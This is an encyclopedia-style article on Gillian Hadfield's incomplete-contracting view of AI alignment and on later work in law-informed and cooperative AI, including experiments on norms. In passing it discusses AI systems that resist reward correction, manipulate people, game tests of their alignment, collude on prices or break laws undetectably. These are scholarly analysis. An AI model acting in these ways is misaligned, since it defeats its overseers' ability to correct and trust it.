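# Gillian Hadfield's influence on the law-and-economics approach to AI alignment

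## Alignment as an incomplete contract: Hadfield's argument

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals and values of the people they affect. Most research on it is done in computer science, but Gillian Hadfield, a Canadian economist and legal scholar, approaches it from law and economics, the field that studies legal rules with the tools of economic theory. She compares the instructions people give an AI system to a contract with gaps. Human societies have long handled such gaps through norms, courts and the prospect of other people's disapproval, and Hadfield argues that AI systems will need access to the same support.

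Hadfield earned a law degree and an economics doctorate at Stanford, where the economist Paul Milgrom supervised her thesis on long-term contracts. Her early articles covered franchise agreements and judges' competence to interpret incomplete contracts. She is now a professor of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University and also belongs to its computer science department, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*. Her argument about AI first appeared in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), a paper she wrote with her son Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a computer scientist at Berkeley. A conference on AI and ethics published it in 2019.

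### Contracts with gaps

Economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party who acts for them the agent. The two seldom want quite the same thing. A homeowner wants a sound roof, while the roofer wants the fee and a short day. In theory, they can remove this conflict with a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. A court might enforce it by awarding damages, or other traders might refuse to deal with anyone who breaks it. Under such a contract, an agent who cares only about her own reward will do exactly what the principal would have wanted.

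No contract spells out every contingency. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

In machine learning, a reward function plays the role of the contract. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, designers assign a number to each combination of situation and action, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points, and never finished the race. This gap between the objective a system is given and what the people concerned value is called reward misspecification.

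Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", rather than a mistake that better engineers would avoid. They support this claim by matching the reasons economists and lawyers give for why contracts are incomplete to reasons why rewards are misspecified.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot think of every side effect |
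| Working out and drafting further terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| Nobody can describe some matters exactly, or prove them to an enforcer | No known technique can teach the system some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward once they know more |
| The parties leave disputes for a third party to settle | Designers leave gaps for a third party to fill |
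| A party keeps silent, or keeps terms vague, for strategic advantage | Designers withhold information from the system to improve its learning, or an advanced system acts to protect its current reward |

The parallels are not equally close. Limited foresight, cost and technical limits carry over easily. Planned renegotiation and third-party settlement are more interesting because they involve leaving gaps on purpose. People who expect to know more later can do better by leaving a term open than by fixing it badly now, and Hadfield argued in 1994 that this can justify leaving terms for a judge to supply. An AI developer faces a corresponding choice between releasing a system with a rough reward and waiting for better information. But the table does not identify the third party who would fill the gaps for a machine, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need special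 legal institutions for this. Strategic behaviour fits least well because, as they concede, designers do not bargain with machines over rewards.

### Whether a machine can be at odds with its designer

That concession points to an objection to the whole comparison. A human agent already has wants of her own, which is why the principal has to pay her. An AI system has no prior interests, since its designer sets its goal. On that view, the designer and the machine have no conflicting interests to begin with, so a theory about divided interests does not apply.

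Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this point themselves. They reply that the system acts on its designer's stated goal, which may differ from the intended one. Once training has begun on a flawed reward, the machine earns reward through actions that work against the human's goal, and the human benefits from stopping it. Economists would call that a strategic interaction. The machine need not be cunning or aware for this to happen, as the boat that circled its targets shows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic". They reserve "strongly strategic" for hypothetical systems that would rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people.

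For strongly strategic systems, the paper offers only suggestions. The first draws on contract renegotiation, where a party to an old contract usually has to be bought out before accepting a new one, at a price set by the old terms. A powerful system might resist a corrected reward in the same way, so designers should choose the first reward with its replacement in mind. Another suggestion draws on Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which able workers prove their ability by getting an education that less able workers would find harder to get. A badly aligned system loses more from human intervention than a well aligned one does, so a system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal whether it is well aligned. The authors acknowledge that a system could undermine this test by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with its overseers and staying quiet about the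 rest.

The reply to the objection shows that interests can diverge, but contract theory also assumes that agents tire, dislike risk and can turn down an offer. Those assumptions matter when the paper borrows particular results.

### Selling the firm to the agent

When a contract leaves a decision open, someone must have the authority to make it. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed in the 1980s that ownership determines who has that authority. Joint profit is highest when the asset belongs to the party whose decisions, among those that no contract can cover, affect the profit most. If that party is the agent, the best arrangement may be to sell her the firm. She pays a lump sum and keeps whatever the firm earns afterwards, so every careless decision costs her money and the contract doesn't need to list such decisions in advance.

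For an AI system, ownership would mean a reward that depends on the final results of an enterprise as well as on the assigned task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its designers could reward it only for correct tags, or also for the size of the network, advertising revenue, success in recruiting staff and avoiding bad publicity. Google's tagging software had labelled Black people as gorillas. A plain accuracy score would count that as one wrong tag among many. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that the error hurt the company on all the wider measures, because it offended values that users, staff and advertisers share.

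The idea is limited because selling the firm to a machine outright would mean giving it the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down. The authors say this insight is already at the heart of the alignment problem. That leaves their advice to feed wider signals into the reward, but these signals can mislead too. For example, a network's advertising revenue may rise while its users grow more miserable.

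### Rewarding what can be measured

The paper's other main source is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Milgrom was Hadfield's thesis supervisor, and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Hart for contract theory (Vaitilingam, *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics*, 2016). Holmstrom and Milgrom began with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

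A hypothetical example shows how the opponents could be right. A teacher has ten hours to divide between test preparation, which the school can measure, and creative work, which it cannot. The value of the teaching is the product of the hours spent on each, because neither is much use without the other. On a flat salary, the teacher is content to split the hours evenly, as the school asks, and the value is 5 × 5 = 25. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. The teacher switches to nine hours of preparation and one of creative work, and the value drops to 9 × 1 = 9. Even if the bonus leads the teacher to work an eleventh hour, also on test preparation, the value is only 10 × 1 = 10. The school pays more for worse teaching, even though it may measure test scores perfectly accurately.

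Whether the bonus does harm depends on how the hours combine into value. If value is the sum of the hours, the even and lopsided splits both give 10, so the bonus does no harm and an eleventh hour is pure gain. The case against the bonus therefore depends on the measured task being a poor substitute for the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom first prove their result for a case like the product of the hours, in which the job is worth nothing if the agent neglects the unmeasured task. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, even to an agent who does not mind risk. They go on to show that a sum can give the same answer if each task has diminishing returns and a mixture is worth more than either task alone. For example, if value is the sum of the square roots of the hours, the even split gives about 4.5 and the nine-to-one split gives 4. The bonus shifts the agent's time further in their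 model than in this example, because the agent finds an hour on either task equally tiring, so any bonus on one task pulls all the time away from the other.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Engineers can fairly reliably reward a quick trip without speeding or crashes, but they find it much harder to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic moving, such as letting another driver in. If they keep sharpening the reward for speed, the weak and noisy reward for courtesy loses what influence it had. It may be better to leave the speed reward deliberately blunt, or sometimes to omit an easily measured goal altogether.

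Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer prefers. This assumption does not carry over from teachers to reinforcement learners, which cannot learn a task that earns no reward, so a flat wage has no direct equivalent. The driving example avoids this problem because courtesy does earn some reward there, however unreliable. The narrower lesson that designers cannot safely perfect one part of a reward at a time still applies.

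### The box and the vase

Both results concern the design of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on how much a working contract depends on the society around it, which economists had to learn from legal scholars and sociologists. They illustrate this with an example from a 2016 catalogue of AI accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, in use, it finds a vase of water in its path. The reward function includes no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot keeps to its path and knocks the vase over. Designers could penalize any effect on the surroundings, but that would also penalize moving boxes. A penalty only for breaking vases wouldn't cover the different objects in the next room.

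Now suppose a person takes the job on the same terms. Her contract pays a sum per box and does not mention vases, and there was no vase in the room when she signed, but she walks around the one that is there now. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by an implied term, an obligation that nobody wrote down but that both parties take to be part of the deal. She expects that breaking the vase would lead to a deduction from her pay, the loss of her job, a worse reputation with other employers, or simply a feeling of shame. Law and custom supply the term. The employer relies on them too, and can sign a short contract because he expects her to fill the gaps predictably. They also protect her, since nobody will hold her to finishing the work if he locks her out of the building.

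This leads to the paper's main conjecture, that any robust solution to alignment will need "normative resources external to the reward structure". Writing a community's norms into the machine would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract, the paper argues, because the right answer about the vase changes with the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical supplies for trauma patients, nobody minds a broken vase. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the answer changes again. The worker copes because she can judge what the people around her would condemn in this case and act accordingly, an ability that Hadfield later named normative competence.

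A machine with the same ability would need to predict the community's judgement and have an incentive to act on it. Human penalties such as fines and lost friendships do not transfer easily to robots. But people also punish themselves through guilt and shame, and Adam Smith described the moral person as one who sees her own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". Designers could imitate this self-punishment by subtracting from the system's reward whenever it predicts that the community would judge an action wrongful. The paper presents this as a different research programme from teaching machines what individuals prefer, because a norm is a pattern in a group's behaviour and cannot be learned from any one member's wishes.

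The paper supports the conjecture only by analogy with humans, without a proof or an experiment. The analogy shows how people manage with incomplete agreements but does not rule out other ways of handling the gaps. An obvious alternative is a robot that is unsure of its goal and stops to ask its owner. According to the paper, such uncertainty can make a system value human input. Asking would save the vase, but it would work less well for a system that meets thousands of gaps a day, or when the vase belongs to a neighbour whom the owner does not mind annoying.

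### Why a group's norms hold

If machines are to rely on a community's norms, it matters where those norms come from and what keeps them in place. Hadfield had already developed a theory of this with Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models it formally, and *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) explains it in plainer terms. Most social scientists treat law as rules that a government enforces. Hadfield and Weingast asked whether a legal order could survive without police, and pointed to medieval Iceland and gold-rush California as places where one did.

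Their model has one seller and two buyers who deal with each other repeatedly. The seller sometimes gets a chance to cut corners at a buyer's expense. Each buyer has her own view of what counts as cheating, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can see. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period, and only a boycott by both buyers is enough to deter the seller. The buyers cannot confer, so each must predict when the other will join a boycott.

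They can do so if they both rely on the same source to determine which acts are punishable. Hadfield and Weingast call this source a classification institution, a term they borrowed from machine learning, where a classifier sorts email into spam and everything else. It can be a court or a village council, and Hadfield's later work also includes shared custom. The institution needs no power to punish because ordinary people do the punishing, including people whom the act did not hurt. This third-party punishment can range from criticism to a refusal to trade. When it works, it produces a normative social order, a stable state in which members of a group punish the same behaviours, so that most people avoid them.

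A group may fail to deter violations if its members disagree about which acts to punish. In another invented example, a violation gains the violator 10, and each of the group's 20 members can impose a penalty of 1. If all 20 punish the act, the violator loses 10 overall. If only 8 punish it because members disagree about what is wrong, the violator still gains 2. A group split 8, 7 and 5 over which of three such acts to punish would deter none of them, even though every member was willing to punish something.

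Even when buyers agree on the label, each still needs a reason to give up a useful purchase to punish a wrong against somebody else. In the model, a buyer acts only from self-interest, not from a sense of fairness. She joins a boycott to protect a system that also protects her, provided the common rules match her own view of cheating often enough. Suppose, with invented figures again, that she loses 3 once by boycotting and 1 per period from unchecked cheating, and that the rules catch half of what she regards as cheating. The boycott then saves her 0.5 in each later period, so she recovers her loss after six periods. If the rules catch only a tenth, this takes thirty periods, and she may not bother. In the 2012 version, her choice is also a signal. If she sits out a boycott, the other buyer and the seller conclude that she no longer finds the rules worth supporting, and deterrence collapses.

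Hadfield and Weingast derive from this a list of features the institution must have, which they call legal attributes. Its classifications must be public, clear and free of contradiction, with a recognised authority to settle doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in Iceland. They must be stable and apply to future conduct, because a buyer bears the cost of a boycott today in order to be protected later. They must also be general enough to extend to unforeseen cases. The reasoning must not depend on who does it, and people with unusual circumstances must be able to present their evidence and arguments. Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had drawn up similar lists to explain what makes a system count as law. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, these features keep self-interested people punishing the same acts.

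The rules must serve everyone whose help in punishing is essential, but they need not serve anyone else. If a boycott by the elite is enough to deter the seller, the rules can ignore the peasants. A government that could enforce anything it liked would not need the legal attributes at all. The 2012 article shows that such an order can be stable, but not how one comes about. Hadfield and Weingast list conditions that may make such an order impossible, including views that differ too widely and officials who take bribes.

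The model can be applied to AI because it assumes only rational maximisers, with no specifically human feelings. Its members could therefore in principle be machines, as Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*. They add that norms and laws also have gaps, which courts and other institutions fill case by case. An AI system therefore cannot learn a complete set of rules in training and has to consult those institutions while it operates. They also expect that AI agents will have to help punish violations, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. In the invented group of 20, if AI agents replaced 12 members and never punished anyone, a violator's loss would fall to 8 again, less than the gain from the violation.

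## How theorists of law-informed and cooperative AI have used the argument

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open who would fill the gaps in a machine's instructions. Several legal scholars have since answered that existing law can fill many of them. Their research, known as law-informed AI, uses legal texts, reasoning and concepts to shape how AI systems behave. Some of these scholars start from Hadfield's comparison between rewards and contracts. Others start from a concern about crime or from the much older law of agency and reach similar proposals, with arguments that do not depend on hers.

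### Learning what people want from the law

John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, borrowed the comparison most directly. In *Law Informs Code* (2022), he treats the goal a person gives an AI system as a contract between them. The contract has gaps wherever nobody has assigned a value to taking a particular action in a particular situation. In human contracts, broad standards such as "reasonable" and "material" often fill such gaps, and Nay wants AI systems to learn these standards from legal records.

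A standard leaves more to judgement than a rule does. A 60-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. For people, a rule takes more effort to write but less to follow. Nay expects that an AI system will need extensive training to learn a standard but can then easily apply it to situations nobody listed. Even simple rules call for some judgement. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits. The programs used the same driving data but differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued.

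Nay's main example of a standard is fiduciary duty, which obliges someone such as an investment adviser to put a client's interests first. This duty is stricter than an ordinary contract, which lets the parties look after themselves, because the client has less information and control than the fiduciary. Nay sees the same imbalance between people and AI systems. By default, any gain from the relationship belongs to the client, so an adviser who sees a chance to profit has good reason to disclose it and ask permission.

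Nay also describes software that turns court opinions into training examples of this duty. In one example, the situation is that M&T Bank's retirement plan offered employees between 23 and 34 investments, and the action is the bank's addition of six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it had bought. The action gets a negative reward because the court viewed the addition unfavorably. Court records have their own bias, since conduct that nobody disputes rarely reaches a court.

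Nay turns to public law for the values of a whole society. He considers statutes better evidence of citizens' attitudes than polls, because legislators who misjudge public opinion risk their jobs. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, shows that lawmakers consider this dangerous. Nay concedes that law also reflects who holds political power, and that an AI system can learn more from it about what to avoid than about what to pursue.

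Nay, the article's sole author, takes the comparison between contracts and alignment from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper, which he cites. He has other sources for each half of the comparison, citing the legal scholar Ian Macneil on contingencies that contracts miss and many computer scientists on faulty rewards. In a footnote, he distinguishes his approach from that of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who want AI to reproduce the cognitive processes by which people judge what is wrongful, whereas he takes the analogy "as inspiration for a legal informatics approach".

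Nay accepts Hadfield's account of the problem but little of her solution, a larger difference than the footnote suggests. In Hadfield's theory, law matters because people learn from it which acts others will punish. Nay leaves punishment out and uses law purely as information. He also expects an AI system to learn standards in advance from past cases, without asking a court what they mean, whereas Hadfield and her co-authors argue that it will have to consult institutions as it works.

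### Obeying the law and serving a principal

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. They note that people already use computers to break the law, and that an agent with an expert's skills could break it for them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, which is about government use, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that an agent should obey the law even when instructed otherwise. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's main innovation is a new legal status that would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a person.

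Hadfield is not an author of the article, and its argument does not depend on her theory of contracts. If an act is harmful enough to forbid people from doing it, that is already a reason to stop an AI agent from doing it. O'Keefe had also proposed a version of the idea three years earlier in *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), where he defined it as compliance with a chosen set of human rules and told a critic that AI need not follow every law. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to develop the proposal. The resulting report, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), does not list Hadfield as an author.

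Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, also writes about principals and agents, but he starts from agency law, which defines an agent's authority and duties, whereas economists study how to reward the agent. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he uses agency law as an "analytic lens" on AI agents and does not examine how it would apply to them in court. He notes that most lawyers think a computer program cannot be an agent under the common law.

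Kolt wrote that article alone, and its resemblance to Hadfield's work is weak evidence of influence because both fields had studied principals and agents long before either of them. His next article, *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026), does cite her. In it, he imagines a company whose human founder leaves the work to AI agents, and refers to a paper by Hadfield and Andrew Koh on an economy of such agents. Kolt argues that these agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. The citation helps make the scenario plausible, but his argument does not depend on it.

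### Legal alignment

Kolt, O'Keefe and Hadfield co-wrote the survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) with fourteen others. They define legal alignment as the field that designs AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They distinguish it from regulation, which places duties on the people and companies that build or use AI, and they want both. They divide the field into three pathways.

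| Pathway | Example | Citations to Hadfield where the survey defines the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Use the content of law as a target | A coding agent checks the licences of the material it puts on a website | None |
| Use legal methods to interpret instructions | A system whose instructions say only "respect privacy" receives a request to unmask anonymous accounts, and considers similar cases and the purpose of the instruction | None |
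| Use legal concepts and institutions as a blueprint | A personal assistant makes payments only within its authority and asks the user when in doubt | Two papers by Hadfield and Weingast |

Designers would start by asking which laws would apply to the system if it were a person. A system that writes advertisements, for example, would avoid fraudulent claims whether or not fraud law covers machines. The designers would still have to decide whether to follow the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are or where the people it affects live. They would also have to choose which areas of law to include and how certain they want to be of compliance.

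The interpretive pathway is for cases that the rules do not settle. A system might compare the new case with earlier ones, apply the conventions courts use for reading statutes, or work out what purpose a rule serves. This is close to Hadfield's concern with gaps, but the survey cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for the point that law gives incomplete guidance, which he made in 1971.

Hadfield's work matters most to the third pathway. Kolt and colleagues cite her articles with Weingast for the claim that law helps people trust and cooperate when they lack information. They then draw on other scholars to suggest structures that AI designers could copy, such as limits on an agent's authority, the fiduciary's duty of loyalty, and shareholders' rights to information and control. Their survey also cites the 2018 paper at the start of its discussion of all three pathways, for the observation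 that law and alignment both face principal-agent problems. That observation motivates the field, but the individual proposals do not depend on it.

Kolt and colleagues prefer law to company-written instructions mainly because democratic institutions make law legitimately, and they cite Hadfield and Weingast's two articles among their support. This goes beyond what the articles show. They explain stability, and a stable order in their model can ignore most of the population. The case for democratic legitimacy needs other support, and the survey by Kolt and colleagues also cites political philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas for it.

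The survey also draws on Hadfield's later work, including her proposals for a register of AI models and for certification by government-approved private bodies. Because she co-wrote the survey, these citations show where her ideas fit in the field but are not evidence that others adopted them independently.

Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, meaning that compliance with the law is necessary but not sufficient. The law does not address many moral questions, and an assistant that flatters its users into poor decisions may break no rule. They concede that strict compliance can also do harm, and that the law excuses some violations, such as those committed out of necessity.

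### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another. Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, not including Hadfield, set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which treats institutions as one of four foundations of cooperation, alongside understanding, communication and commitment. The following year, Hadfield and five co-authors argued in a *Nature* comment that machines must learn to find common ground. She thus helped present the field to other scientists. The 2020 agenda's attention to institutions fits her theory, but economists and game theorists had long studied institutions as aids to cooperation.

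Hadfield is also one of many co-authors of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. It covers the harm that can arise when AI systems interact, even if each does what its user wants. For instance, AI systems that set prices might collude. Kolt and colleagues suggest that systems designed to follow competition law could prevent some collusion before a regulator had to step in. They add that this works only if the law covers the conduct. That is a serious limit here, because American law against price fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors, and pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without one.

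Joel Leibo, another author of the 2020 agenda, led a group that published a theory of appropriateness in 2024, without Hadfield. The theory concerns how the right way to behave depends on the setting, which is close to what she calls normative competence. The legal alignment survey cites it only for the general point that AI systems should behave in ways that suit their context. Their shared interest in context does not show that either theory depends on the other.

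### Fixed laws and changing norms

In 2026 Hadfield co-wrote two pieces whose positions seem hard to reconcile. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell list law-following AI among approaches that treat democratic values as "static parameters". They call these approaches worth pursuing but predict that any attempt to encode laws or norms in AI systems will almost surely fail, because people keep changing norms through what they do and what they punish. In the survey, she and her co-authors make the content of law a target for alignment.

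The criticism is only partly fair to law-following AI. Kolt and colleagues cite O'Keefe and his co-authors for the point that a target based on law changes whenever legislators amend the law. They also suggest that a system could consult an up-to-date legal database for the relevant jurisdiction each time it acts, so it would not depend on a list of laws fixed during training.

A case from the Knight essay shows how far this helps. A retailer's AI agent deals with a supplier that has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants its money before it delivers the next order. An agent that had learned the law only in training would know that people must obey court judgments, but not that this one existed. A database of court orders would solve that problem, and Hadfield and colleagues propose that the state provide such a service. The agent still could not learn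 from the database how long the retailer may acceptably delay payment. For that, it has to predict how the community's institutions would judge the delay, or ask them. The two positions are compatible here, provided the system looks up and interprets the law when it needs it.

Following the text of the law and predicting what people will punish lead to different behaviour when people tolerate what the law forbids. Kolt and colleagues worry about a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law, even when someone aboard has a medical emergency and both the public and lawmakers would accept speeding. A car that followed only the text of the traffic code would keep to the limit. A car built as the Knight essay recommends would also predict whether anyone would condemn or punish the speeding, and would probably go faster. Good legal interpretation narrows this difference, because a court might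 accept a defence of necessity. But if inspectors never enforced a factory safety rule, the same kind of prediction would give an AI manager a reason to ignore it.

### Punishment, unjust laws and good values

Hadfield's theory relies on sanctions, and legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey questioned in 2019 whether sanctions would work on machines. In a passage that Nay quotes, they point out that courts can rely on most people's wish to stay out of jail, but a robot will respond to a penalty only if its algorithm takes the penalty into account. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal to subtract from a system's reward when it predicts disapproval would meet that condition, but designers would still have to choose how much to subtract. If a wrongful act adds 10 points to the reward and the predicted disapproval subtracts 8, the system will still go ahead.

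Nay avoids this difficulty by using law as information, but information alone gives a system no reason to obey. A system that knows tax law well could use it to find loopholes, a risk Nay acknowledges. Kolt and colleagues look to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" from which people accept law as a standard for their own conduct and do not merely try to avoid penalties. They suggest that AI systems might adopt something similar, but they leave open how to train a system to do so.

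Another objection is that law is itself incomplete, so it cannot fill the gaps in anything else. Hadfield agrees that law is incomplete, and for that reason she emphasizes institutions that settle doubtful cases. Kolt and colleagues reply that every set of instructions in ordinary language has gaps, including the ones AI companies write. Legal systems at least have precedents, conventions of interpretation and rules about who decides. This is a good reason to prefer law to a company's list of principles, although it assumes that AI systems can reason well about law.

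Laws that are clear but unjust are harder to deal with. Kolt and colleagues say that a well aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about cases such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. These exceptions weaken the claim that law is a lower bound, because deciding which laws count requires a standard other than the law of the land. They mention international human rights law as one candidate. They also warn that systems free to choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

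Hadfield and Weingast's model does not help with this problem, but the Knight essay adds that in a democracy, the institution that classifies behaviour must also reflect the equal worth of the community's members, who must ultimately control it. That control would weaken if AI systems began writing the laws they were supposed to follow, and Nay would reserve lawmaking for humans.

A final objection is that a system can predict punishment accurately without having good values. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking a rule earns an agent 10, the penalty is 50, and the authorities catch one violation in ten. The expected penalty is 5, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will break the rule. Hadfield and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish competence, the ability to anticipate and avoid sanctions, from compliance, which means following the community's classifications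 even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They propose to measure compliance by counting an agent's punishable acts, whether or not anyone punishes them, so the agent in the example would score badly despite its profit. The distinction follows Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person tries not to deserve blame, even when nobody would blame them.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about secret violations, as long as testers can find them. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who train systems to score well on tests of legal compliance may inadvertently teach them to break the law in ways that are hard to detect. The distinction does less to address the worry that the community's own standards are bad, because an agent that complied fully with the standards of a cruel community would still act cruelly.

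## Experiments on whether artificial agents can learn and sustain norms

Hadfield's proposal depends on normative competence, the ability to work out what a community punishes and act accordingly. She and her collaborators have tested parts of this since 2018, first with simple simulated agents and later with large language models. In their latest tests, a leading model usually followed an unfamiliar norm once somebody stated it, but the models often failed to discover such norms on their own.

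### Why a group might keep silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses the term "silly rules" for norms that groups put effort into enforcing even though their content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as dress codes. Its main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men make their arrows with dark feathers and keep them warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They mock the one man who uses bright feathers. An AI system that learned only what makes an arrow fly would break the group's rules too.

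Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help members of a group learn whether others will enforce its important rules. A member benefits from the important rules only if enough others punish violations, and she cannot see directly how many will. Each silly rule gives her another chance to find out, with little at stake.

They tested this in simulated groups of 100 members. The program repeatedly paired members, making one a possible victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then broke the rule unless the bystander was a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff was zero either way. Members could leave for a payoff of zero, so staying was worthwhile only if more than half the group were punishers.

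In one test, 60% of group members were punishers, but members had little confidence in that figure because their estimate rested on the equivalent of two observations. A single meeting with a non-punisher cut the estimate to 40%, too low to make staying worthwhile. Where nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, members saw ten bystanders for every important interaction and could correct an unlucky start at little loss. About 75% of these groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% were punishers and members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster.

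Silly rules help only if punishers lose little by signalling in every interaction that they will punish. If each signal reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02, a punisher in a group with nine silly interactions for each important one loses 0.2 per important interaction. That equals a victim's expected gain when 60% of the group are punishers, and a punisher is the victim only half the time. Silly rules therefore harmed groups whose members were already confident, and those with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. The design also favours silly rules by letting them add interactions without taking time from the important ones.

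### Learning to punish

Members of these groups knew the rules from the start and never changed type. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues used agents that had to learn everything by trial and error. *PNAS* published the study in 2022.

The agents collected 24 kinds of berry, worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and from 100 steps after an agent ate it, every berry that agent collected was worth only 1 point. The delay made the cause hard to learn. Agents could also fire a punishing beam. Firing it lost an agent 20 points, and being hit lost an agent 35. Some populations had no taboos. In others, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the other agents, and any agent that hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of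 15. A third set of populations also had a taboo on a harmless berry.

A taboo on eating a poisonous berry helped the agents. Adding a pointless second taboo, on a harmless berry, made them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they earned more in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had expected this because a second taboo leads to more violations, which give agents more practice at punishing, and the skill is the same whichever berry is forbidden.

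This result supports Hadfield's view that silly rules can help sustain a normative order. It is weaker evidence for the harder claim in her work with Weingast, that self-interested people will give something up to punish wrongs against others. The game marked the violators and rewarded each correct punishment, so agents did not have to judge anyone or give anything up.

Köster and his co-author Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind have since helped to develop a rival account of why norms are arbitrary. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that people act by completing familiar patterns, much as a language model predicts the next word. They explain differences in norms between groups by the groups' different histories, without using payoffs. They object to Hadfield and Weingast's model, among others, on the grounds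 that such models depend on payoffs the modeller has to choose and that small changes can reverse the results. The 2018 simulation is open to this objection, since the signalling cost determines whether silly rules help or harm. But the 2026 paper is theoretical and includes no experiment to decide between the accounts, and Leibo and colleagues agree that sanctions maintain norms.

Agents can also cooperate without punishing one another. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents make formal contracts. They proved that if the agents can observe the whole game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every stable outcome is the best one for the group. In their experiments, they needed a special training method to reach good outcomes. The proof fits Hadfield's argument because it relies on the kind of contract she says people can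 seldom write.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) comes closer to contradicting her. Its agents inferred norms by watching experienced agents, sustained them as the population changed, and converged on shared norms when none existed at the start, all without sanctions. But the agents complied with whatever norms they inferred, so the study shows that a group can learn and pass on rules without punishment, not that selfish agents would obey them.

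### Finding out whom a group obeys

The berry-eating agents never had to work out what was forbidden. In a 2023 paper that Hadfield did not co-author, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues had agents learn this from public approval and disapproval. *Normative Modules* (2024), by Sarkar, Blair, Hadfield and colleagues, points out that newcomers seldom see so many sanctions in real life. It proposes that an agent should instead find out which institution the group obeys. The agent is given a normative module, a separate component that infers a group's norms and applies them to the agent's actions.

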